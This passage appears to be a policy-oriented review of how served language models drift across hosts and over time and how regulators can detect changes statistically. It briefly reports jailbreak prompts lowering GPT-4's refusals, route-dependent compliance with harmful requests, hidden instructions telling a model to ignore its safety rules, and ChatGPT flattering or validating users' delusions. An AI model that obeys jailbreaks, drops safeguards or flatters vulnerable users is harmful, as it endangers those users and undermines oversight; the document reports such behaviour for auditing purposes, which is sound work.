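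If an education ministry wants to approve ChatGPT for schools, it therefore has to test the app itself, on the plan that pupils will use. This takes more work than testing an API, because the ministry has less control over the settings and may have to enter many questions by hand. An API test can still help it find likely weaknesses with less work, but the ministry should then repeat the questions that revealed them in the app before approving it.

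### The same model at different hosts

A government that keeps a register of tested models will soon find one model under several names. Anthropic's API serves Claude Haiku 4.5 as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date, and Amazon Bedrock adds "anthropic." to the front and another version code to the end. In October 2025 Anthropic told customers that snapshots with the same date were "identical across all platforms". That may well be true of the weights, but hosts can add their own filters or serve a model at a different precision.

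Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it on Bedrock until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, but Bedrock served it until August 2026. If a regulator let a model's certificate lapse on the day the developer retired it, a hospital using the model through Amazon could run an uncertified system for months, perhaps without knowing.

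In June 2026, *the name is not the model*, a single-author post on the forum LessWrong, provided some direct evidence of how much the route to a model can matter. The author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. The paired requests went out at the same time with the same visible settings. Eleven language models from different developers graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57 per cent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google.

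Both routes nearly always refused the gravest requests, such as those about explosives and mass poisoning. Almost all of the gap came from requests about hacking, fraud, misinformation and similar matters. The safety filters that Google lets customers adjust do not seem to explain the gap, since switching them off made almost no difference to the answers from its own API.

The version name did not distinguish the two systems. On 23 June, after the overall compliance rate through OpenRouter had fallen, the author used OpenRouter to select two routes that it labels as different Google services. Both returned the name gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219, but one complied with about 27 per cent of the requests and the other with a few per cent. A tester could not have resolved the discrepancy by requesting that dated version from Google, because Google's API rejects the dated name and accepts only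 the general one.

The test covered one model and 100 prompts, and the author presents it as proof that such gaps exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. It also began with an instruction to be as helpful as possible, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. The author can't tell whether the difference came from the weights, the hidden instructions or something else, and the labels for the two routes are OpenRouter's own. Whatever the cause, a regulator could not have relied on a pass on one route when judging the other.

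### Language, kind of answer and time

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and reached much the same conclusion about public records as the scorecard did. None of the 13 providers met the paper's full standard for a chain of custody. They did not consistently name the version they had evaluated, show in the API which version they were serving, or say which changes in behaviour would lead them to repeat a safety test or narrow an earlier claim.

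The researchers added four small tests of served models. They found that behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3. They also repeated queries over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, and found that behaviour can vary over time. Like any outside tester, they could not trace these differences to a cause.

Another test concerned answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which are hard to score. If someone asks for a dangerous dose of a medicine and the assistant replies with advice on where to get help, a program that looks only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might record a failure, although the answer is arguably better than a bare refusal. If a provider changes the model's style from refusing to redirecting, the measured safety score could fall while users are no worse off. The Gemini comparison had a related problem. An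 automatic count that relied on a particular tag in the answer put Google's compliance rate at 6 per cent, half what the graders found, because many answers were in ordinary prose without the tag.

In the remaining test, behaviour varied with language within a single deployment. This can undermine a certificate even if the provider changes nothing and the tester has recorded the right name, host and date. Most published safety benchmarks are in English, so a country whose citizens mainly use another language can't assume the results apply there. An assistant that passes in English might do worse in Swahili, so a Kenyan agency would need to ask questions in Swahili of the same product that people use, and have Swahili speakers check at least a sample of the scores.

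## How far behaviour has moved between two tests

Few researchers have put the same questions to the same model name at two different times. Their results range from almost no change to a complete reversal, and some of the most striking changes depend on how the researchers scored the answers.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. They asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

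The June version's score of 51.1 per cent mostly reflects the mix of numbers in the test. Half of them were prime, and the June version answered "not prime" 98.7 per cent of the time, so it would have scored about 2 per cent on the primes alone and almost 100 per cent on the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had reported similar findings. A more reliable finding is that the June version had stopped showing its working, with an average answer of about four characters, compared with 638 in March. The March version had depended heavily on that working, as it scored only 59.6 per cent without the instruction to think step by step.

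The programming score has a similar problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge could not run the result. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70 per cent of the problems, compared with 52 per cent for the March version, so the code itself had improved. But the formatting would have broken a product that ran the answers directly, and the 10 per cent figure is the relevant one for a company selling such a product.

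The comparison is also weak evidence about silent updates, because OpenAI offered the two snapshots at the same time and openly as different versions. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of an upgrade that customers could avoid by pinning the March snapshot.

Their results on a US medical licensing exam got less attention but may be more useful to a regulator. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, and an overall score reflects only the net change.

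### One dated name, a year apart

The most thorough test of a fixed model name is Facchini's. Models read a short start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins. The founder had attended either a prestigious university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 combinations, and each model judged every combination 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run. Facchini ran the test on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and on 18 and 19 October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

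Of the four models in the 2025 test, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. In 2025 it gave founders from prestigious universities 16,950 euros more on average than other founders. In 2026 the gap was 12,966 euros.

Facchini mainly reports such gaps as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the individual amounts spread around their average. It was about 36,000 euros in 2025, so a gap of 16,950 euros gives a d of 0.47. A year later d was 0.37. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

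Some of the other effects changed more. In 2025 the model favoured founders with French names over those with White American names (d = 0.30), but in 2026 it no longer did. The penalties for having studied in China or Britain instead of the United States shrank by 60 and 79 per cent respectively.

Facchini tracked nine effects and first tested whether the nine changes, taken together, were larger than chance would produce. The result was F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005. F compares the size of the changes with the expected random variation, and the p-value means that an unchanged model would produce a combined change at least this large about once in 200 comparisons.

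The evidence for any single change is weaker. If a researcher runs nine independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 37 per cent. Facchini therefore used the Holm correction, which sets a much stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The strictest version of the analysis also treated the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 requests, as the independent units, because a model probably reacts to the same name in much the same way each time. None of the nine changes passed that version. The fall in the university premium passed only when every request was counted as independent.

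Even the joint p-value of 0.005 may well be too low. Facchini estimated chance variation for the single effects by repeatedly resampling the data, but the joint p-value seems to come from a standard formula. That formula tends to give too many false alarms when there are few independent units, and here there are only 36 names for nine effects.

The questions did not cause the change, since the prompt files from the two waves are identical. But in 2025 Facchini's software did not save the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer covers that period. The only evidence of which model answered is the code that sent the requests. Even if the requested model did answer, it is impossible to tell from the answers whether OpenAI changed the serving stack or replaced the model. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after collecting both waves. Something behind the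 name probably changed, but it is hard to tell how much.

An auditor who reported in 2025 that the model favours graduates of prestigious universities would still have been right a year later, but one who reported that they get about 17,000 euros more would have been out by 4,000 euros.

### When a successor takes over

Facchini also compared the four models from 2025 with their successors. The direction of the university bias was the same in every case, but its size and form varied.

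| Original and successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor | d, original | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 and V4 Pro | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, Large 2411 and Large 2512 | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

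In three of the four pairs, the gap in euros and d lead to different conclusions about how much behaviour changed. Mistral's successor model had a slightly smaller gap in euros, but its d more than doubled because the spread of its amounts fell from 106,000 to 39,000 euros. For OpenAI, the gap nearly doubled but d hardly changed. A regulator who hasn't chosen a measure before the retest could report whichever result is more convenient.

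The joint test found a difference in all four pairs. When the university premium was tested alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day. In the other pairs, the successor was tested a year after the original, so those comparisons mix the effect of time with that of the new model.

DeepSeek's results would be the easiest for an auditor to misread. The original model funded founders from prestigious universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in the amount shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid to successful founders would have recorded a large improvement.

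To check that the bias did not depend on the original pitch, which was for a language-learning tool, Facchini repeated the test with five other businesses. The premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. For each model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium across pitches, measured as d, was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. Over a year, GPT-4.1's premium changed by a factor of only about 1.3. New questions written for a retest could therefore easily change the result more than a change in the model does.

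### Five weeks and thirty days

The October 2026 wave included a repeat of the original pitch after five weeks, when five models were still available under unchanged names. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large, no change survived correction, and GPT-4.1's d only went from 0.37 to 0.38. Claude Fable 5.1's d rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that survived correction. Its gap roughly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, although the API returned the same model name both times. The shift could be due to a change in infrastructure, which Anthropic's promise about fixed names doesn't cover. But Facchini repeated each run only once and can't say whether the shift was lasting or reflected an unusual day.

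GPT-5.6 Sol's d fell by half in five weeks, from 0.34 in September to 0.17. But it had also risen during the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. A tester with only one number for each date could have mistaken this instability for an update.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested far more often and used the chat apps themselves. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, in the weeks before the US midterm elections, Vasilyev asked each of five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 possible reforms from 1 to 5. The five were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

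Most of the judgments were steady. For the presidential actions, two answers from the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day. Over the following weeks the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except at Mistral. In most cases, switching to another chatbot changed a judgment more than asking the same one a month later.

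But there were also three abrupt changes. On 27 September Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, and the chatbot's interface changed. From that day the chatbot gave milder scores, its stated confidence in them fell from about 4 to 3 out of 5, and its comments on the actions became almost three times as long. Its confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. According to its release notes, Mistral moved accounts in phases from 14 September, so two testers using the chatbot on the same day could have had different systems.

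Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end date of its training data. On six days in September it gave August 2026 instead, and on those days its comments were about 16 per cent longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial. Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under that name, because the behaviour changed on the same days as the stated date. The stated date alone would be poor evidence of this, since a model's description of itself is unreliable.

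Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September, at both effort settings. At the higher setting, about 14 per cent of its scores for presidential actions on those days were zero, compared with 2.5 per cent or less on other days. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. A ministry that tested Opus 5 on 16 September would have found it more cautious than a ministry that tested it a week later.

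Vasilyev checked all three changes by randomly reassigning the days to groups many times, and differences as large as the real ones rarely appeared. This method treats the days as interchangeable, but neighbouring days may resemble each other, which would make a coincidence look rarer than it is. The Mistral change is still convincing because it was large and came on the day the interface changed. The Opus episode is less certain because Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the results. Vasilyev therefore also compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days from then on, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5 per cent level.

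Another measurement comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which studied how models' answers to moral dilemmas change with the wording, the order of the options and the labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accessed under a fixed API name, the influence of the printed order shifted by 0.091 over seven weeks, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible influence. The change is small and based on only 11 matched groups of questions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the answer word and its position on the page had a combined influence of 0.91, ten times as much. Rewording a yes/no question between two tests can therefore affect the results far more than drift of this size.

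### Safety behaviour

A safety regulator will care more about whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or still responds helpfully to users in trouble. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user for 20 turns. Graders marked each of ChatGPT's replies for helpful behaviour, such as contradicting the user or suggesting outside help, and for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. Between August and October 2025, ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed under the same API name, while ChatGPT-4o's results remained stable.

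The API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, was an alias, so the simplest explanation is an ordinary model update. A difference in method is another possible explanation, because the August data came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, while Kirgis and colleagues ran the October conversations themselves with much of its software. But a change in the scoring or the simulated user should have changed ChatGPT-4o's results too, and those stayed the same. In the team's own tests, ChatGPT-5 behaved better through the API than any other combination of model and route, so the reversal was apparently an improvement. Someone who relied on the August result in October would have judged the model too harshly.

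Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. If a government tested the API one year and the app the next, it could easily mistake these differences for drift.

Chen and colleagues also tested refusals by asking both models 100 sensitive questions that they were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 in March 2023 and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8, a change small enough to be due to chance. When the questions were combined with a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the safeguards, GPT-4's figure fell from 78 to 31, while GPT-3.5 still answered 96 in June. Again, the March and June versions were openly identified as different snapshots.

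There is much less evidence about how refusals change under a fixed model name, though Huang's data offer a little. Two of the dilemmas, both involving vets, triggered refusals in some models. In each of two rounds about two weeks apart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of the roughly 6,000 requests about these two dilemmas and none about the other 18. GPT-5.6 Luna refused none of the more than 50,000 requests it received in each round. These results are reassuring only for clear cases. A model that refuses a question every time has to change a good deal before its refusal rate falls noticeably, so borderline requests would be a more sensitive test.

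A model's reasoning setting can also hide a change in safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Ordinary provider updates may never have this effect, but providers do adjust reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. A safety retest should therefore record the reasoning setting and, where possible, test the model with reasoning both on and off.

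### Telling drift from ordinary randomness

Before deciding that a model has changed, a tester needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 with a survey of opinion questions. When they gave the survey to the same version twice, 2.8 per cent of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of the answers differed, far more than repetition alone would explain.

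The normal amount of variation depends on the model. Huang sent thousands of identical prompts twice to models whose names had not changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 per cent of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figure was 85.6 per cent, with gaps of three days to two weeks. Luna's lower figure seems to reflect a less consistent model rather than drift, because agreement was no better after three days than after two weeks and the model's average position on the dilemmas barely moved.

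These rates give a rough idea of how far a score can move by chance. Suppose a ministry puts 100 yes/no questions to an unchanged model twice, and each changed answer is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. At Luna's rate, about 14 answers would change, and the score would usually move by no more than 7 points. At Sonnet 4.5's rate, about one answer would change, and the score would rarely move by more than 2 points. A 5-point drop could therefore be chance for Luna, but for Sonnet 4.5 it would suggest that the model had changed.

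The direct way to find the normal range is to run the whole test twice on the same day, as Vasilyev did. Kaplan calls a comparison between two samples of the same model a null test, since the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. A same-day comparison of a served model is only approximately a null test, because the provider could change something between the runs. Running the test at several times of day would also show whether the results depend on the hour. These repeats have to be part of the original test, because repeats done only at the second date won't show how variable the model was at the first.

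The tester's own tools can drift too. A new version of the scoring software, or an update to the language model that grades the answers, could change the result even if the tested model stays the same. To check for this, the tester can store all the answers from the first test and grade them again alongside the new ones. The tester can also rerun the test on an open model whose weights they have kept, since that model cannot have drifted.

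More questions usually help more than a better judge. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the tested models, not the AI model that graded them. But the extra questions have to be different, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions, so it counted each group of six as one unit. Counting all 180 prompts as independent, when they came from only 30 questions, would overstate the result's precision. Facchini grouped the requests by founder name for the same reason.

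Regulators will often want separate results for many languages, topics or groups of users, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Correcting for this makes real changes harder to detect, as the GPT-4.1 results show. Relying on one overall score can also hide changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven kinds of behaviour while the combined score did not move. It is better for a ministry to decide before the first test which few results matter most, correct for those, and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

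A test that finds no significant change does not prove that the model stayed the same, since the test may have been too small to detect a change. In the GPT-4.1 data, Facchini could rule out a change of 0.2 in d for five of the nine effects, but could not rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them. A ministry that reports "no change" after a retest should also report the largest change that the test could have missed.

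## Detecting a change from outside

A full retest like Facchini's shows how much a particular behaviour has changed, but it takes thousands of requests, and a ministry can't run one every day on every product it has approved. Researchers have therefore developed tests that need fewer requests and check only whether an endpoint still gives the same answers in the same proportions as before.

In principle, the provider could tell outsiders when a model changes. OpenAI's older API returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which according to OpenAI's documentation identifies the configuration that handled the request. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name, including the dated snapshots, returned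 between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accompanied more than 19 per cent of a name's answers. Anyone who treated a new code as a sign of an update would have seen constant updates. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated, and its newer API omits it. Outsiders therefore have to look for changes in the answers themselves.

### The question as a statistical test

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and the full set of these probabilities is its distribution. Let P be an endpoint's distribution when the ministry tested it, and Q its distribution today. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the distribution hasn't changed, so P = Q. The tester can't see P or Q directly, only a sample of answers from each.

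The tester calculates a single number that is larger the more the two samples differ, then finds its p-value. If the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05, the tester rejects the assumption that nothing changed and reports a change. The test's power is the probability that it will detect a real change.

A permutation test shows how much the number would vary if the endpoint had not changed. The tester mixes the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the number again. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range that chance alone produces. If P = Q, the labels "old" and "new" carry no information, so the real number should usually fall within that range.

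The same reasoning works if P comes from a model's published weights instead of an earlier date. The test then checks whether a host is serving the model it advertises.

### Comparing samples of text

The most widely applicable method needs nothing but text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked a model to continue each one. They collected about ten continuations per fragment from each side, with a limit of 50 word-pieces, and measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same word-piece. The distance between the samples is then:

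distance = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer)

Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose two old answers match at 10 positions on average, two new answers also match at 10, and an old and a new answer match at only 7. The distance is 10 + 10 − (2 × 7) = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about 10 and the distance would be about zero.

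In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against alterations such as coarser numerical precision and hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected a short round of retraining on computer code in more than half of the trials, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that retraining a model for one purpose also changes its answers on unrelated subjects, so a tester may not need to guess in advance what the provider will change.

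### Comparing an API with weights on file

If the model is open, the tester can run the published weights and use them as the reference. The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, works like this:

1. Put a prompt to the API once and to the reference model 100 times.
2. Score all 101 answers by how unlikely they are under the reference model. At each point in an answer, the reference model ranks every possible next word-piece by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the word-pieces in the answer.
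3. Find the place of the API's answer among the 100 reference answers. This is r = (L + U × E) / 100, where L is the number of reference answers with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and check whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the reference model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the host serves something else, the values of r will tend to bunch together. Zhu and colleagues measure the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

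ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value of r. The square brackets compare each value with where it would be if the values were evenly spaced. With four prompts, evenly spaced values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, giving the minimum ω² of about 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 would give about 0.61.

The test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was less reliable at detecting versions with four-bit weights and missed most of those with eight-bit weights. Running the same weights on a different type of chip did not trigger it, which helps a regulator avoid an alarm every time a host buys new hardware. But a government can't use this method on a closed model.

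### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities (logprobs) along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next word-pieces, including those it didn't choose, so they contain far more information than the text alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for a single word-piece in reply, and record the 5 to 20 logprobs that come with it. They call this method logprob tracking.

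Logprobs vary slightly from one request to the next even if nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. If a word-piece is missing from one of the returned lists, the tester fills the gap with the lowest logprob on that list. The test statistic is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Here k is the number of different word-pieces, and a and b are each one's average logprobs before and after. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

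Suppose a tester sends "x" three times before a suspected update and three times after it, and the API returns logprobs for two word-pieces.

| Word-piece | Logprobs before | Logprobs after | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.62 | 0.10 |
| "a" | −1.58, −1.60, −1.62 | −1.38, −1.40, −1.42 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. In terms of probability, "the" has fallen from about 61 to 55 per cent, and "a" has risen from about 20 to 25 per cent. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three. Only the real division and its mirror image give an S as large as 0.15, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With three answers on each side, the p-value can never be lower than 0.10, even when the difference looks obvious, as it does here. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 possible divisions, and an equally clean shift would give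 a p-value of about 0.00001.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, comparing ten answers from the original model with ten from an altered version. It could detect a single step of further training. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when half the weights were removed.

### Prompts with two nearly equal answers

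Chauvin and colleagues later developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for the many APIs that don't return logprobs. It needs only the first word of each answer and relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely next word-pieces are almost exactly tied.

The method works because of the temperature setting. A model gives each possible next word-piece a raw score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. For two word-pieces with scores z₁ and z₂, at temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((z₁ − z₂)/T). If the two are the only real candidates and their scores are tied, each comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. The table shows how often one of them appears after a tiny update raises its score by 0.01.

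| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 50.25 per cent |
| 0.01 | 50 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 0.001 | 50 per cent | 99.995 per cent |

At temperature 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice the change. At 0.001, a couple of dozen would be enough. If one answer to a prompt is clearly the most likely, a low temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer every time before and after a small update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect on prompts whose top answers are tied and impossible to detect on the others.

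Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and random variation in the serving stack produce many near-ties. To find them, the tester sends a large number of very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears. For every later check, the tester sends the same five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

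In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the proportions of the answers had moved and averaged the result over the prompts. The simplest rule, reporting a change whenever one of the old answers fails to appear, would raise far too many false alarms with only three requests per prompt. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two words on each prompt gives the same word all three times a quarter of the time, so at least one of the five prompts would trigger the rule in about three checks out of four.

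### What it costs to watch 100 endpoints

In their two papers, Chauvin and colleagues estimate the cost of hourly checks for a year, assuming prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection score | Requests per hour | One endpoint, per year | 100 endpoints, per year |
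|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.92 | 1 | $0.14 | $14 |
| B3IT | 0.90 | 15 | $2.20 | $220 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | 25 | $146 | $14,600 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | 100 | $332 | $33,200 |

B3IT's score comes from a different set of altered models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. All the models in these experiments were small, with at most nine billion weights. The later paper also found better settings for Model Equality Testing, which raised its score to 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

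The prices also cover different amounts of testing. The figures of $0.14, $146 and $332 cover one new answer per prompt each hour, but the detection scores are based on ten answers per prompt from each side, so a tester would have to wait ten hours to collect enough answers for one test. Running a fresh ten-answer test every hour would cost ten times as much. For 100 endpoints, that is $140 a year for logprob tracking, $146,000 for Model Equality Testing and $332,000 for the algebra questions. B3IT's $2.20 already covers a complete check every hour.

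Few ministries would need a full text comparison every hour. Running Model Equality Testing once a day on 100 endpoints would cost about $6,000 a year. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a volunteer project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, an amount a government can easily afford.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested a newer text-only method on more recent closed models in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They repeatedly ask a model to pick an item from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. How often it picks each item works as a fingerprint, because the proportions differ between models. The researchers tested 16 models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.5, and usually detected when one had replaced another. A check takes 250 requests and costs between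 0.3 and 4.8 cents, so checking 100 endpoints daily would cost roughly $110 to $1,750 a year. The detection results are for swaps of one whole model for another, so it is less clear how well the method would detect light retraining of the same model.

### Keeping false alarms down

With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a tester who checked one unchanged endpoint every hour for a year would run 8,760 tests and get about 438 false alarms. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter rule for declaring a change.

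Chauvin and colleagues monitored live endpoints by comparing each day's 24 answers with the previous day's, updating the comparison every hour. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The shift in the worked example had an S of 0.15, so they would not have flagged it. The method's ability to detect a single training step in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what this monitoring would have caught.

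Another approach is to let evidence build up over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a stored baseline. It combines the p-values from successive rounds and reports a change once the total evidence passes a set threshold. The latest answers then become the new baseline. In trials on a model that the researchers ran themselves, the system detected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

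### What monitoring has found

In the largest of these field studies, which used logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Not every endpoint was available throughout, and the total came to 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year). They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint-year. At that rate, a state watching 100 similar endpoints would have to investigate about 86 suspected changes a year, and the staff time would probably cost far more than the requests.

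The rate of change varied widely among providers. Fireworks had nine changes on 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint-year, while Nebius had seven on 36 endpoints, or 0.9 per endpoint-year. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, but this covers only 6.9 endpoint-years, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint-year. The OpenAI result also applies only to changes large enough to pass the strict threshold.

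Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on models with open weights. A hosted version of such a model can change even though anyone can download the original, because each host has its own serving stack. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore has no list of confirmed changes to check its results against, and some of the 37 may be false alarms.

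B3IT has had a shorter trial, in which Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. The higher rate could come from a more sensitive test, a different selection of endpoints or chance, given the short trial. One shift occurred when the host Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger Mistral model on 29 January 2026, a change it recorded in its public changelog. Two more were on DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model name to a newer version the same month, so the other two hosts may have done something similar.

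In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether nine companies offering Meta's Llama models were serving the published versions. They audited 31 endpoints, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged the 11 whose answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed all of theirs. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers.

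Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A regulator that tested Meta's weights would have learned little about the model Perplexity's customers were using.

### What an alarm does and does not show

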